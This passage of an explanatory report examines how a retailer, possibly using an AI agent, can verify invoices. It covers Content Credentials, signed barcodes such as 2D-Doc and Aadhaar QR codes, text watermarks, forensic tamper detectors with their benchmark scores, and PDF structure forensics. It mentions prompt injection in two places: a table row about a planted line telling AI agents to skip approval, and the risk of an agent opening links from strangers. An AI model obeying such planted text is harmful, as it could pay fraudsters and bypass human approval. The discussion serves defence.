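Microsoft describes a programme that "defines and enforces" security levels, which seems to conflict with the UMBC group's account of weak certification, partly because they are discussing different products. The levels apply to products that write manifests, while the UMBC group's complaint about missing security requirements concerns validators. Its complaint about self-reporting applies to both kinds of product, so the retailer would still depend heavily on what the software company told C2PA.

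The claims made for Content Credentials are a separate problem. In its security guidance, C2PA aims only to prevent unauthorised changes to a file or its manifest, and acknowledges that anyone can remove the manifest altogether. The UMBC group argues that promotional material, including a video by Adobe, has sometimes gone further, encouraging people to treat a record of a file's history as proof that its content is true.

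Government advice has been optimistic. In January 2025, the NSA and partner agencies published guidance that linked Content Credentials with an "effective, secure, and robust technical standard". Fifteen months later, a group that included an NSA researcher found that the specification didn't meet its security goals. The guidance is still partly right, because a signed history gives a relying party more evidence than ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit.

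The UMBC group wants mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can replace, protection for the entire file and independent security audits before governments rely on the system. Until then, it advises against using C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. It doesn't discuss invoices, but paying €18,400 to an account because a manifest is valid would carry a similar risk.

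## What can still be verified after a document is printed, scanned or photographed?

Digital signatures and Content Credentials depend on the original file, but many invoices reach the retailer on paper, as a scan or as a phone photograph. The best evidence that survives is a signed barcode, a printed code that contains the document's main details and the issuer's digital signature. France, Germany and India already use such codes on official documents. A signed barcode protects only the details inside it, so the account number on the joinery's invoice would be unprotected if the barcode left it out. Watermarks can also survive printing, but they are better at identifying a page than at showing whether somebody has altered it.

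### Why a file's signature doesn't survive printing

Suppose the joinery emails a correctly signed invoice, and a clerk prints it and scans the printout into the invoicing system. The words are the same, but the scan is a new file with different bytes and no digital signature. Even a sharp screenshot loses the signature, because it captures only what is on the screen.

Signing an image of the page wouldn't solve the problem, because changing even one pixel changes the hash. An A4 scan at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, and many of them will differ between two scans of the same sheet because the paper lies at a slightly different angle and the sensor adds different noise. The joinery could sign only the text, but then the retailer's OCR would have to recover every character exactly, and one misread letter would make a genuine invoice fail verification.

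A signed barcode avoids this by carrying its own exact copy of the text. It also includes extra data for error correction, which a barcode reader can use to recover the exact bytes the issuer signed even if the code is slightly blurred or creased.

### How a signed barcode works

BSI's *Optically Verifiable Cryptographic Protection of non-electronic Documents (Digital Seal)* (2020), a guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes one design in detail. The issuer makes the code as follows:

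1. It chooses the details to protect, such as a name, a date and a document number.
2. Its software writes each detail as a tag for the type of information, a length and a value.
3. The software adds a header that identifies the signer's certificate, and signs the data with the secret key.
4. It turns the header, details and signature into a two-dimensional barcode, such as a QR code or a Data Matrix, and prints this on the document.

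The relying party's software reads the code, finds the certificate named in the header and tests the signature with the public key. It then compares the details in the code with those on the page. The signature test fails if somebody has changed the data in the code. If they have changed only the page, the signature is still valid, and only the comparison reveals the change.

These codes hold little data. In BSI's guideline, the code on a paper document for refugees arriving in Germany has 48 by 48 blocks and holds at most 172 bytes. It protects two lines with the person's name, nationality, date of birth and similar information, plus a registration number. These 84 characters fit into 56 bytes because the encoding packs three characters into two bytes. A signature made with a 256-bit elliptic curve takes another 64 bytes. A 2,048-bit RSA signature would take 256 bytes, which is more than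 the code can hold.

BSI requires each block to be at least 0.3386 mm wide on an ordinary inkjet printer, so this code would be about 16 mm across. In a scan at 300 dots per inch, each block is about four pixels wide. If the agent's software then shrinks an A4 page from 2,480 to 1,620 pixels across, as some models require, each block shrinks to about 2.6 pixels, which may be too few to read the code reliably. It would be safer for a separate program to read the code from the full-size scan and give the agent the result.

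The guideline also lists weaknesses. The issuer can't update the keys or the signature method on a document it has already printed, and wear can make a code unreadable. The code also doesn't protect against copying, so a good photocopy of a genuine document passes the same check as the original. Some labels and documents therefore include a very fine pattern that loses detail each time somebody prints or scans it.

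### Visas, electricity bills and identity cards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, uses this design for visas and calls the code a visible digital seal. BSI uses the same visa format. Biometric Update's *Veridos supports ICAO standard update for biometric verification of travel documents* reports that ICAO's standard also covers emergency travel documents. Businesses could use similar codes, since a standard from ISO (2023) describes visible digital seals for any type of document or object.

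France's version, 2D-Doc, began with the electricity bills, telephone bills and tax notices that people presented when applying for a passport or a social benefit. The interior ministry wanted to protect these documents, according to *PRESENTATION GENERALE DU CEV* (2020), a paper from CFONB, the French banking standards committee. A 2013 decree then barred the offices that issue identity and travel documents from refusing a proof of address protected this way. In 2020, no official text required anyone outside public administration to add or accept the codes, though some employers already put them on payslips.

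*French 2D-Doc*, by the software company Scandit, shows what one of these codes contains, using a sample proof of address. The signature covers a name, a postcode, the town of Metz, the country, and a header with the document type and dates. It doesn't cover anything else on the page, so somebody could change the amount due on a bill used as proof of address without causing a mismatch.

Scandit's software extracts the fields and the signature from a code but doesn't check the signature against France's list of trusted signers. A fabricated code with a meaningless signature could therefore produce fields that look like those from a genuine one. An agent needs to know whether a program has verified the code or only read it.

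The scheme also has gaps in coverage. In February 2025 the member of parliament Louise Morel pointed out in *Extension du dispositif 2D-DOC à l'avis de taxe foncière* that property-tax notices had no code, so tenants could not check that a supposed landlord owned the flat in the way that landlords could check tenants' documents. Morel listed bank-detail slips, which French people give to anyone who needs to pay them, among the documents that did have codes. Such a slip could be more useful to the retailer than a signed invoice. If the joinery's bank signed a slip with the joinery's name and account number, the retailer would have evidence from someone other than the joinery.

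The signed QR code for Aadhaar, India's national identity number, goes further by including a photograph. UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, has offered these codes since 2018. UIDAI's *Secure QR Code Reader* lists the holder's name, date of birth, gender, address and photograph among the contents, along with a 2,048-bit signature. If a fraudster puts a new photograph on a genuine card, it won't match the one in the code. A stolen card would still pass unless somebody compares the photograph with the person presenting it.

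UIDAI's *Aadhaar offline verification Handbook* (2026) says that lenders often use OCR to extract details from Aadhaar cards. OCR reads altered text as readily as genuine text, but the signed code lets the lender check the details without contacting UIDAI's central database. For a loan file, that check is much stronger evidence than a language model's assessment of how the card looks.

### Which changes to the joinery's invoice would a code expose?

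India also puts signed codes on business invoices. West Bengal Commercial Taxes, a state tax department, lists the supplier's and buyer's tax numbers, the invoice number, the date, the value and the number of line items among the details in the code, but not a bank account number.

Suppose the joinery prints a signed code with the same details on its invoice. Somebody changes the account number on the page from 4417 to 9052 and leaves the code alone. The signature is still valid and every detail in the code matches the page, but the retailer has the wrong account number. If the joinery had included the account number in the code, the mismatch between 4417 and 9052 would reveal the change. Adding a 22-character international account number would take only 18 bytes in BSI's format.

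| What happened to the invoice | Code without the account number | Code with the account number |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody raised the total | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Somebody changed 4417 to 9052 | No mismatch | Mismatch |
| Somebody added a line telling AI agents to skip approval | No mismatch | No mismatch |
| Somebody copied the code onto a fabricated invoice with a different number and total | Mismatch | Mismatch |
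| Somebody sent an exact copy of an invoice the retailer had already paid | No mismatch | No mismatch |
| An employee entered 9052 before the joinery signed the code | No mismatch | No mismatch |

The retailer's accounting software should catch the exact copy, because the invoice number is already in its records. If someone removes the code, the retailer will notice only if it knows that the joinery's invoices normally have one. CFONB also warns that a code can't correct information that was wrong when the issuer entered it, which is the problem in the last row.

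These results assume that the software compares the page with the code. If an agent takes the account number from the page and uses another program only to check that the code's signature is valid, it will pay 9052 even though the code contains 4417. Taking the account number from the verified code would avoid this. CFONB expects companies to benefit from loading the data automatically in this way, though the agent would still have to read the list of doors from the page.

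Comparison can also cause false alarms. BSI recommends tolerating small errors because printing and scanning are imprecise. That tolerance makes sense for a name with a smudged letter, but not for an account number, where a single digit matters. If OCR misreads a genuine 4417 as 4477, the software should report a mismatch, and a clerk can resolve it by looking at the page.

### When the code holds only a web link

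Many QR codes contain no signed details. GS1 Canada, part of the organisation that manages product barcodes, gives an example that contains only a web address. To a person, this code looks much like a signed one. The retailer might receive an invoice with such a code labelled "scan to verify", but the code itself proves nothing, because anyone can print a code that links to any web address.

The retailer therefore needs to compare the link's address with one it already has on file from a source other than the invoice. A forger could link to a website that displays the joinery's logo and confirms the false invoice. That site could even have a valid security certificate, because an ordinary certificate shows only that the browser has reached the address in the link, not that the address belongs to the joinery.

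Opening the link also gives an agent more text from a stranger, which could include prompt injection. If the link leads to the joinery's real site, the agent can use it as a form of online confirmation. Unlike a printed code, which can't change after the joinery sends it, the site can also show that the joinery has cancelled or corrected an invoice.

### Watermarks in black text

An invisible watermark takes up no space on an invoice, but it is not well suited to detecting the altered account number. Young and colleagues distinguish fragile watermarks, which mild changes destroy, from robust ones, which survive certain changes. Printing and scanning would probably destroy a fragile watermark even in a genuine invoice. A robust watermark is likely to survive both the scan and a change of four digits, so it would not reveal the alteration.

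Watermarks are also hard to hide in text, because a page of black letters on white has few of a photograph's subtle colours and textures. In January 2026 the same researchers described a lack of robust techniques for black-and-white images. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show why this is hard and how researchers are making progress.

These watermarks hide a string of ones and zeros in the page. According to *TRACE* (2026), some methods change the proportion of black pixels in each letter, which printing and scanning easily disrupt. Others replace letters with slightly different versions from a prepared set. These survive printing and scanning better, but no set can cover every language, font and style of handwriting.

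Scanning software often converts pages to pure black and white, which can also make a watermark harder to read. *CoreMark* (2025) tested an earlier font watermark, AutoStegaFont, on 52 letters in the Calibri font. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on clean images and screenshots, but converting these to black and white lowered it by almost 20%. The same conversion lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pages that had been printed and then scanned or photographed. The watermark relied on the edges of the letters, which the conversion often changes.

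CoreMark instead finds the longest continuous strokes in a letter and makes them slightly thicker for a zero or thinner for a one. It skips characters such as commas, which are too small to hold the mark reliably. Its accuracy on screenshots was above 94%, even with 10-point type. At 94%, a 64-bit identifier would contain about four errors on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of reading all 64 bits correctly would be about 2%. A practical system would need error correction, which uses more letters, and an invoice may not have enough.

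*TRACE* moves the end of a stroke in each chosen character so that that end's distance from another point represents a zero or a one. Printing and scanning alter this shape less than they alter the number of black pixels. TRACE achieved more than 5% higher accuracy than earlier methods after documents passed between screen and paper. This suggests that robust text watermarks are becoming possible, although the figures come from the developers' own tests.

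These watermarks would be poor at detecting edits even with better accuracy. TRACE is mainly meant to protect documents and trace leaks, for instance by showing which copy of a confidential file somebody photographed. If somebody changes 4417 to 9052, the edit affects only the few bits hidden in those digits, and error correction may repair them. The retailer would then find the joinery's genuine watermark on an altered invoice.

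Fingerprints, which can serve as soft bindings for Content Credentials, have a similar weakness because they also match near-duplicates. Young and colleagues explain that a program computes a soft fingerprint from a simplified, lower-resolution version of the image. Suppose the program divides an A4 page into a 32 by 32 grid and records the average darkness of each rectangle. Each rectangle is about 6.6 by 9.3 mm, so changing a few small digits hardly affects the recorded values.

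### When the scanner signs the file

A retailer that receives paper invoices can also have its mailroom, or an outside scanning service, add an electronic seal to each scan, which protects the file from then on. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, such a seal attests to the integrity and authenticity of data, in this case the scanned file. The seal comes from whoever scanned the page.

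Suppose a service scans the joinery's invoice on Monday morning and adds a seal with a trusted timestamp. On Friday, the retailer can check that the file came from that service and that nobody has changed it since Monday. This check would reveal whether an employee had altered the account number in the stored scan. But it wouldn't reveal that the number was wrong if the paper already had 9052 on it. The service would have to examine the paper separately to find evidence of tampering, and even a careful examination wouldn't help if the forger had altered the PDF before anyone printed it.

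The distinction matters more when an organisation throws the paper away. A seal can later show that the scan is unchanged, but nobody can check the paper for erased ink or a pasted strip. According to a company press release on PresseBox, Germany's E-Government Act has had rules since 2013 for public authorities that scan paper documents and destroy the originals. The authorities must use state-of-the-art safeguards, and BSI publishes guidelines on these.

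A signed barcode on the paper fills part of this gap, because it remains visible in the scan. The retailer could then check both the joinery's signature in the code and the scanning service's seal on the file. This works only if the scan is sharp enough for software to read the code. If the service shrinks the page too much before sealing it, the seal will still be valid, but the retailer won't be able to check the joinery's signature.

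As with signed PDFs, the agent needs the signer's name as well as the result of the signature check, or it could mistake the scanning service's seal for the joinery's. It could make the same mistake when a stranger emails a scan signed by a phone app.

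## How reliably do forensic detectors find altered pixels?

If the joinery's invoice arrives without a signature, a manifest or a signed barcode, the retailer can still run a forensic detector on the image of the page. Detectors are good at finding some edits, mainly the kinds they were trained on. They do much worse on unfamiliar documents, edits made with AI tools and recompressed files. None of the detectors that researchers tested in 2026 performed consistently well enough to clear an invoice for payment on its own. When forgeries are rare, even a fairly good detector flags more genuine documents than forged ones.

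### The traces an edit leaves

A camera, scanner or program normally processes a whole page the same way, so many detectors look for an area that was processed differently from the rest.

JPEG compression leaves one such history. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and turns each block into 64 numbers that describe its coarse and fine detail. It then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. The 64 step sizes form a quantisation table, and larger steps give a smaller file with less detail. *DocQT* (Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a program compresses the picture a second time, the numbers form patterns that depend on both tables.

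Suppose a scanner saves the joinery's invoice with a step of 5 for one of these numbers, and an editing program later saves it with a step of 3. After the first save, the number can only be a multiple of 5, such as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. Dividing these by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Apart from small rounding errors, 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur in the untouched parts of the page. Digits that the forger drew between the two saves were compressed only once, so the numbers there can take any value. A detector can learn to mark the area where the missing values appear.

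Noise is another trace of alteration. TruFor, a general detector included in several of the 2026 tests, combines the visible picture with a map of its faint noise. Its developers trained the noise part on real images with 512 different editing histories. TruFor produces a map of suspicious pixels, a score for the whole picture and a second map of where its results are uncertain.

Edges and textures can also reveal an edit. A pasted digit may be slightly bolder than its neighbours, or the background may change abruptly around it. Some detectors add a map of edges to become more sensitive to these differences, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged identity documents (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026).

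Developers usually train a detector on document images paired with masks that mark the altered pixels. The detector learns to give each pixel a score between 0 and 1. Large collections of handmade forgeries are hard to get, so developers rely mostly on forgeries made by a program. One widely used collection, DocTamper, has about 170,000 images, and a detector trained on it has the same name.

Dhouib and colleagues found that programs that generate forgeries automatically often paste in text with a different font or noise level, or cut through the middle of a character. Careful forgers rarely leave such flaws, so a detector trained on automatic forgeries can score very well by learning to find them and still miss a real forgery.

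### Four digits on a white page

Changing 4417 to 9052 alters very few pixels. On an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, a digit in 10-point type is roughly 21 pixels wide and 29 high. The four digits cover about 2,400 of the page's 8.7 million pixels, or 0.03%. Most test collections are easier because their altered areas are larger. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight collections of text-filled images, in which the typical altered area ranged from 0.27% to 4.17% of the picture. In older collections of edited photographs, the altered area was usually 10% to 30%.

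Two of the 14 detectors, PSCC-Net and MVSS-Net, also shrink every image to 512 by 512 pixels before checking it. Each digit on the joinery's invoice would then be about four pixels wide and four high, which leaves little room for fine traces of editing.

A document's white background makes altered pixels even harder to find. A photograph of a street has texture nearly everywhere that a detector can compare with the edited area, but blank paper has little, so a patch of it can blend in without a visible boundary. Scanning and file conversion also add marks that a detector may confuse with editing.

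If the joinery emails a PDF straight from its accounting program, the text may never have had any camera noise or JPEG compression. If a forger then changes the account number inside that PDF, the software draws 9052 exactly as it would have drawn 4417, so there may be nothing wrong with any pixel. Any evidence of the edit would be in the file's structure.

### Small edits by AI tools

In an earlier test of inpainting, *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two image models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram v2 Edit, to change one field in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. It then tested existing detectors, without further training, on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine documents.

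| Detector | AUC on the AI edits | AUC its developers reported | Images in the developers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 0.96 | Edited photographs |
| DocTamper | 0.563 | 0.98 | Documents like those in its training |

TruFor ranked the forged document above the genuine one in about three of every four pairs. DocTamper did only slightly better than guessing, although its developers designed it for documents.

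TruFor scored 0.96 on photographs and 0.751 on AI-edited documents. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the drop reflects a change in the type of image as well as the type of edit. They suggest testing TruFor on documents with conventional edits to separate the two effects.

Detection may also depend on the editing tool. TruFor's AUC was 0.778 on Gemini's edits and 0.521 on Ideogram's, but only 85 test forgeries came from Ideogram, so the true figure for that tool could be between about 0.45 and 0.60. TruFor's weak result on GPT-Image-2's edits also suggests that the tool matters.

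About a third of the 4,061 edits changed a telephone number or part of a shop's address, because one of the source collections had labelled those numbers. They are probably a fair substitute for account numbers, since nothing else on the page has to match them. A forger who changes several amounts on one receipt might leave more for a detector to find.

Staff of Scam AI, which sells detection, co-wrote both the Wu and Zhao papers. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues, whose paper has no link to Scam AI, also found that detectors did poorly on documents unlike those they were trained on.

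### Good ranking, poor marking

To be useful to a clerk, a detector has to mark the right part of the page. Zhao and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are altered with the share of altered pixels that the detector marked. A perfect score is 1. If 200 pixels are altered and the detector marks 100, 50 of them correctly, the two shares are 50% and 25%, and the F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33.

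They ran all 14 detectors as published and counted a pixel as marked altered if its score was at least 0.5. Many detectors ranked altered pixels above genuine ones fairly well but had an F1 close to zero. On one set of receipts, for example, FFDN had a pixel-level AUC of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.04.

The table shows the F1 of four detectors on four of the collections.

| Test images | DocTamper | ASCFormer | TruFor | CAT-Net |
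|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents edited automatically | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Receipts edited automatically | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Receipts edited by hand | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Other text edited by hand | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

DocTamper scored 0.91 on the collection its developers trained it on, and it almost completely failed on the other three. The two good results on automatically edited receipts may overstate how well detectors work, because Dhouib and colleagues report that the model that made those edits often left obvious flaws. The receipts edited by hand are closest to the joinery's problem, but the test included only 35 of them.

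No detector met Zhao and colleagues' standard for reliability, an F1 of at least 0.3 on at least six of the eight collections. The best document detector and TruFor both averaged 0.34, so specialist training did not raise the best average.

The paper attributes the poor results more to the threshold than to the detectors, and argues that users could recover much of the lost performance by choosing a new threshold from a few sample documents. The evidence is mixed. A new threshold raised FFDN's F1 on the receipts from 0.043 to 0.102, which is still very low. The paper also reports that PSCC-Net improved from 0.104 to 0.319 on another collection, but its main results already list 0.316 for PSCC-Net there with the standard threshold, so that gain may not be real.

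Even with the best possible threshold for each image, which nobody could know in advance, no detector scored above 0.32 on the hand-edited receipts or 0.27 on the other hand-edited text.

It also isn't clear whether to raise or lower the threshold. Zhao and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to detectors marking far too much, with TruFor marking 15% to 25% of the pixels. Yet the thresholds that helped were between 0.02 and 0.15, and thresholds that low make a detector mark more. Some detectors may mark too many pixels and others too few, so the retailer would have to test its chosen detector on its own invoices.

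These F1 figures cover only forged images. They don't show how often the detectors would mark something on a genuine one.

### When somebody saves or scans the page again

A forged invoice may pass through several programs before the retailer checks it, and each may compress it differently. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues studied this at MAIF, a French insurer that receives more than 100,000 documents a month for claims alone. They found 859 different quantisation tables in 13,455 images from MAIF's files. The DocTamper collection has one, and the most varied public collections they list have six.

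This is partly because software makers choose their own compression tables. A picture saved at 80% quality in Adobe Photoshop has roughly the same compression as one saved at 91% in the standard JPEG software. Developers who train a detector only on the standard settings therefore leave out most of what an insurer receives.

The researchers trained two versions of FFDN, which takes the quantisation table as an input, and two of Mesorch, which doesn't. They trained one version of each with standard compression settings and the other with MAIF's. The results table gives each version's F1 score on DocTamper's test documents.

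| Test documents | FFDN, standard training | FFDN, MAIF training | Mesorch, standard training | Mesorch, MAIF training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not compressed again | 0.927 | 0.954 | 0.751 | 0.818 |
| Compressed again with standard settings | 0.633 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.578 |
| Compressed again with MAIF's settings | 0.708 | 0.853 | 0.703 | 0.704 |

Saving the images once more with MAIF's settings lowered the standard FFDN's F1 from 0.927 to 0.708. Training on those settings raised FFDN's F1 to 0.853 but did not improve Mesorch under the same conditions. The benefit seems to depend on whether a detector can use the table directly, although two detectors are too few to be sure.

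Training on MAIF's settings also reduced false marks. When the insurer's genuine documents were compressed again with those settings, the share of pixels FFDN wrongly marked fell from 0.023% to 0.009%. (The paper's larger claim of a nearly tenfold fall compares documents that had been saved again with documents that hadn't.) On an A4 scan, 0.009% is still about 750 pixels, slightly more than a printed digit takes up. The average doesn't show whether the false marks were concentrated on a few pages or spread over many, so MAIF can't use it to estimate how many genuine claims the detector would delay.

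Better compression data did not help the detectors find careful manual edits. The researchers kept text that professional editors had altered by hand out of the training data, and no version of either detector had an F1 above 0.074 on it. Two of the four researchers work for the insurer MAIF, which would use such a detector on its own claims.

Printing and scanning a document probably removes more evidence of editing than resaving the file does. The scanner makes a new picture of the whole page, so the old and new digits get the same scanner noise and compression. A wrong font or a crooked digit can survive this, but much of the digital evidence probably won't. Das and colleagues note that reprinting a forged identity document can expose the forgery or hide it. Zhao and colleagues didn't test printing and scanning, so the effect on their 14 detectors is unknown.

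Some detectors can tell that an image is a photograph of a printout or a screen. This is useful for an identity card, because the customer should be holding the original. It means little for an invoice, since people routinely print and scan those.

### Images from AI generators

Other detectors try to tell whether an image model made the picture, instead of searching for a boundary between old and new pixels. Developers have trained these mainly on ordinary photographs. To see how much that matters, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects and had the same image models make a version of each. All six detectors they tested had a lower AUC on the documents, by about 0.07 on average.

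They then built a larger test, AIGDoc, with about 27,000 AI images in 17 groups. Five groups contain whole pages generated from written descriptions, and the other 12 contain edits to real documents. Half the images in each comparison were genuine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Nine existing detectors had average accuracies between 50.6% and 70.2%.

The best detector, PROBE, was right 99.5% of the time on whole pages from ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, but only 51.2% of the time on whole pages from GPT-Image-2. The retailer wouldn't know which generator a forger had used, so it couldn't know which figure applied. PROBE's AUC on the GPT-Image-2 pages was 0.758, so a different threshold would have caught more of them.

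A single threshold may not suit even a single page. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, a detector called B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 on areas without text and 0.21 on areas full of it. With these thresholds, it caught 43% of the generated images from the blank areas and 59% from the dense ones. For most of the detectors tested this way, areas with more text were more informative. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, B-Free caught a larger share of the generated images from the blank areas, which might lead a user to think that text makes detection harder.

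The test most similar to the joinery's emailed invoice used edits to documents that had always been digital. PROBE's AUC was 0.02 on one set of these edits and 0.00 on another. This is far worse than guessing, and means that PROBE almost always scored genuine documents as more suspicious than edited ones. The two groups evidently differed in some consistent way, perhaps just in image size. A retailer that had tested PROBE only on photographed documents would have had no warning of this failure.

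### Identity documents at strict settings

Detectors should work better on identity cards than on invoices. Genuine cards of one type all have the same layout, fonts and background, so a detector has a fixed pattern to compare with, whereas suppliers can design their invoices however they like.

Forensic detectors still perform unevenly. Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on artificial identity cards that the models had not seen. At strict settings, even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the forged cards.

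The survey also describes a 2025 competition, the DeepID Challenge, in which 26 teams tried to detect digital edits. The organisers used a public collection and 20,000 private images of real identity documents. TruFor and another existing detector had average error rates of roughly 24% to 31% on text edits and 37% to 58% on swapped faces. Guessing would give 50%. Some teams did better than these detectors, but none could reliably locate small text edits whose edges blended into the background.

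Detectors do better when the task is narrower. In one study in the survey, developers adapted a detector to new countries using genuine cards from just 50 people per country. At the threshold where its false-positive and missed-forgery rates were equal, both were about 3.1%. The test covered only printed copies and cards displayed on a screen, so it doesn't show how well the detector would catch an edited file.

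In another study, researchers grouped 20,448 Canadian identity documents by appearance and found 276 forgeries, including 222 that the existing detectors had missed. Grouping can work because forgers reuse their methods. It might also help an insurer that receives many forgeries from one source, but not a retailer that receives a single altered invoice.

### Attempts to improve the detectors

Dhouib and colleagues tried to remove the misleading flaws from training data. They built TDoc-2.8M, a collection of about 2.8 million genuine and altered document images, using one program to reject mismatched text and another to reject badly cut characters. To isolate the effect of their method, they trained seven detectors on its forgeries and on forgeries that older methods made from the same source images. Training on their forgeries raised F1 by an average of 23.1% in relative terms. A gain of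 that size would raise an F1 of 0.20 to about 0.25, which is still far from reliable.

Fu and colleagues got a larger gain on forgery methods their detector had not seen. They trained it on 46,000 photographs of documents and copies that an older image model had reconstructed, and had it examine the part of each page with the most text. It averaged 85.3% accuracy on AIGDoc, although none of the test images came from that older model. A version that was trained on ordinary photographs and examined the centre of each page averaged 69.5%. However, accuracy was only 60.5% on whole pages from Google's Nano-Banana-2, and 50% on that model's edits to digital documents.

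A third approach trains a language model, such as TextShield-R1 (built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL), to read the text and explain what looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues left such models out because they usually describe an edit or draw a box around it instead of marking the exact pixels. Das and colleagues report that two similar models, FakeShield and SIDA, did not generalize to text edits on identity documents. They report that GPT-4o, a general model, did better because it detected odd fonts and contradictions between fields.

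GPT-4o, however, did little better than chance on the AI-edited receipts and forms, where Wu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.509. A plausible reason is that a changed telephone number contradicts nothing else on a receipt, whereas the dates and numbers on an identity card often have to agree. The joinery's account number is more like the telephone number, because changing it would probably not contradict anything else in the document.

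### How many alerts would be real?

Suppose a company receives 10,000 documents, of which 1% are forged. Its detector catches 60% of the forgeries and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It therefore catches 60 of the 100 forged documents and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 60 of its 159 alerts, or 38%, are correct.

Those invented rates are fairly generous. In the smaller experiment by Fu and colleagues, DDA caught the most AI-made document photographs, finding 59.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. If it performed equally well on the company's documents, it would find about as many forgeries as those rates imply but raise five times as many false alarms.

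| Detector | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | Genuine documents flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |
| DDA's measured rates | 59 | 41 | 495 | 11% |

At MAIF's volume of 100,000 documents a month, the hypothetical detector would wrongly flag 990 genuine documents if 1% were forged. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each would need 165 hours to review them.

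The documents without an alert need care too. In the first illustration, 9,841 documents raise no alert, and 40 of them are forged. The chance that any one of them is forged therefore falls only from 1% to about 0.4%, and an agent that paid them all automatically would pay on 40 forgeries.

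## What do a file's structure and internal consistency reveal?

A PDF contains evidence that doesn't appear on its pages, such as the name of the program that produced it and traces of earlier versions. This evidence is most useful to a relying party that knows what the issuer's genuine files look like. In a test from October 2026, a program that had this information flagged no genuine files and caught every forgery by less informed forgers, but it missed every one by a forger who knew what it would check. Simpler checks on the content, such as adding up an invoice, catch careless changes but rarely help when a forger replaces one valid account number with another.

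### Traces in an unsigned PDF

Most PDFs include the name of the program that produced them and the dates they were created and last modified. Anyone can edit this metadata, so *Robust PDF Files Forensics Using Coding Style* (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021) looks for clues in the rest of the file. The PDF format allows many ways of writing the same page, and each program has its own coding style. Microsoft Word, for example, puts the same few bytes on the second line of every file and writes two trailers.

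The researchers compared 900 sample files and wrote 192 rules for recognising which of 11 programs produced a file. The rules identified the right program for 74% of 10,892 papers from a cryptography archive. They recognised 141 of the 147 Word files but only 40% of those from xdvipdfmx, a less common program. They were right for 48% of papers from HAL, a French archive, because its software adds a cover page to every paper and leaves its own traces in the file. These figures are approximate because the researchers took the correct answers from the metadata, which they consider unreliable.

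Fonts can also reveal an edit. A PDF often contains the fonts it uses, and an editing program may add one that the issuer never uses.

The way a program saves changes can also leave clues. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (Grobler, Makura and Venter, 2025) explains that a program can either rewrite the whole file or add an incremental update. An update may redefine an object, such as a font or a page. If somebody changed the joinery's account number this way, a forensic program might still find the old object containing 4417 in the file. A full rewrite normally removes the old version, but it may add a new program name or modification date.

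People easily miss such leftovers. In the loan study by Ren and colleagues, some forged pay stubs still had the original account holder's name in their bookmarks, and no reviewer mentioned it.

None of these traces proves fraud. The joinery might add a missing order number to a finished invoice, which would create a second revision and a new modification date. To interpret these traces, the retailer needs to know how the joinery normally makes its invoices.

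### How TrustPaper learns what is normal

*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* describes a program for checking French sick-leave certificates, which online medical services often deliver as PDFs. Its developers tested it with two invented issuers whose files differ in several ways:

| Feature of the file | Issuer A | Issuer B |
|---|---|---|
| A second revision | Suspicious, because A writes each file once | Normal, because B adds a revision when it signs |
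| Two redefined objects | Suspicious | Normal, because signing redefines two |
| A web-page converter named as the producer | Suspicious, because A uses a different program | Normal |
| The font Vera | Suspicious, because A uses Courier and Helvetica | Normal |

TrustPaper learns a profile from genuine certificates, 20 of them for issuer A. For fonts and program names, it records every value that appears in any certificate and those that appear in all of them. For counts, such as the number of fonts or revisions, it records the range. It also notes what never appears, such as a modification date. The developers then attach rules to the profile, each worth a fixed number of points. To check a new certificate, the program does the following:

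1. It rejects the file if it can't read it or finds dangerous active content.
2. It compares the file with the issuer's profile and notes which rules the file breaks. An extra redefined object is worth 45 points, an unknown font 65, and a modification date from an issuer that never writes one 80.
3. It groups the rules into modules, such as metadata, fonts and revisions, and gives each module the points of its most serious broken rule.
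4. It calculates a weighted average of the modules and, separately, 90% of the highest module score. The larger result is the final score.
5. It labels a score of up to 49 "authentic", a score above 49 and up to 69 "suspicious", and anything higher "falsification". Here "authentic" means only that the file fits the profile.

In the developers' worked example, someone had used an ordinary editing program to change the date on a certificate from issuer A. The file named that editor, had a modification date and contained an unknown font. The metadata module scored 85 and the fonts module 65, with weights of 0.35 and 0.30 out of a total of 1.30. The weighted average is (0.35 × 85 + 0.30 × 65) ÷ 1.30, or 37.9. The final score is the higher of this average and 0.9 × 85, which is 76.5, so the file is labelled "falsification".

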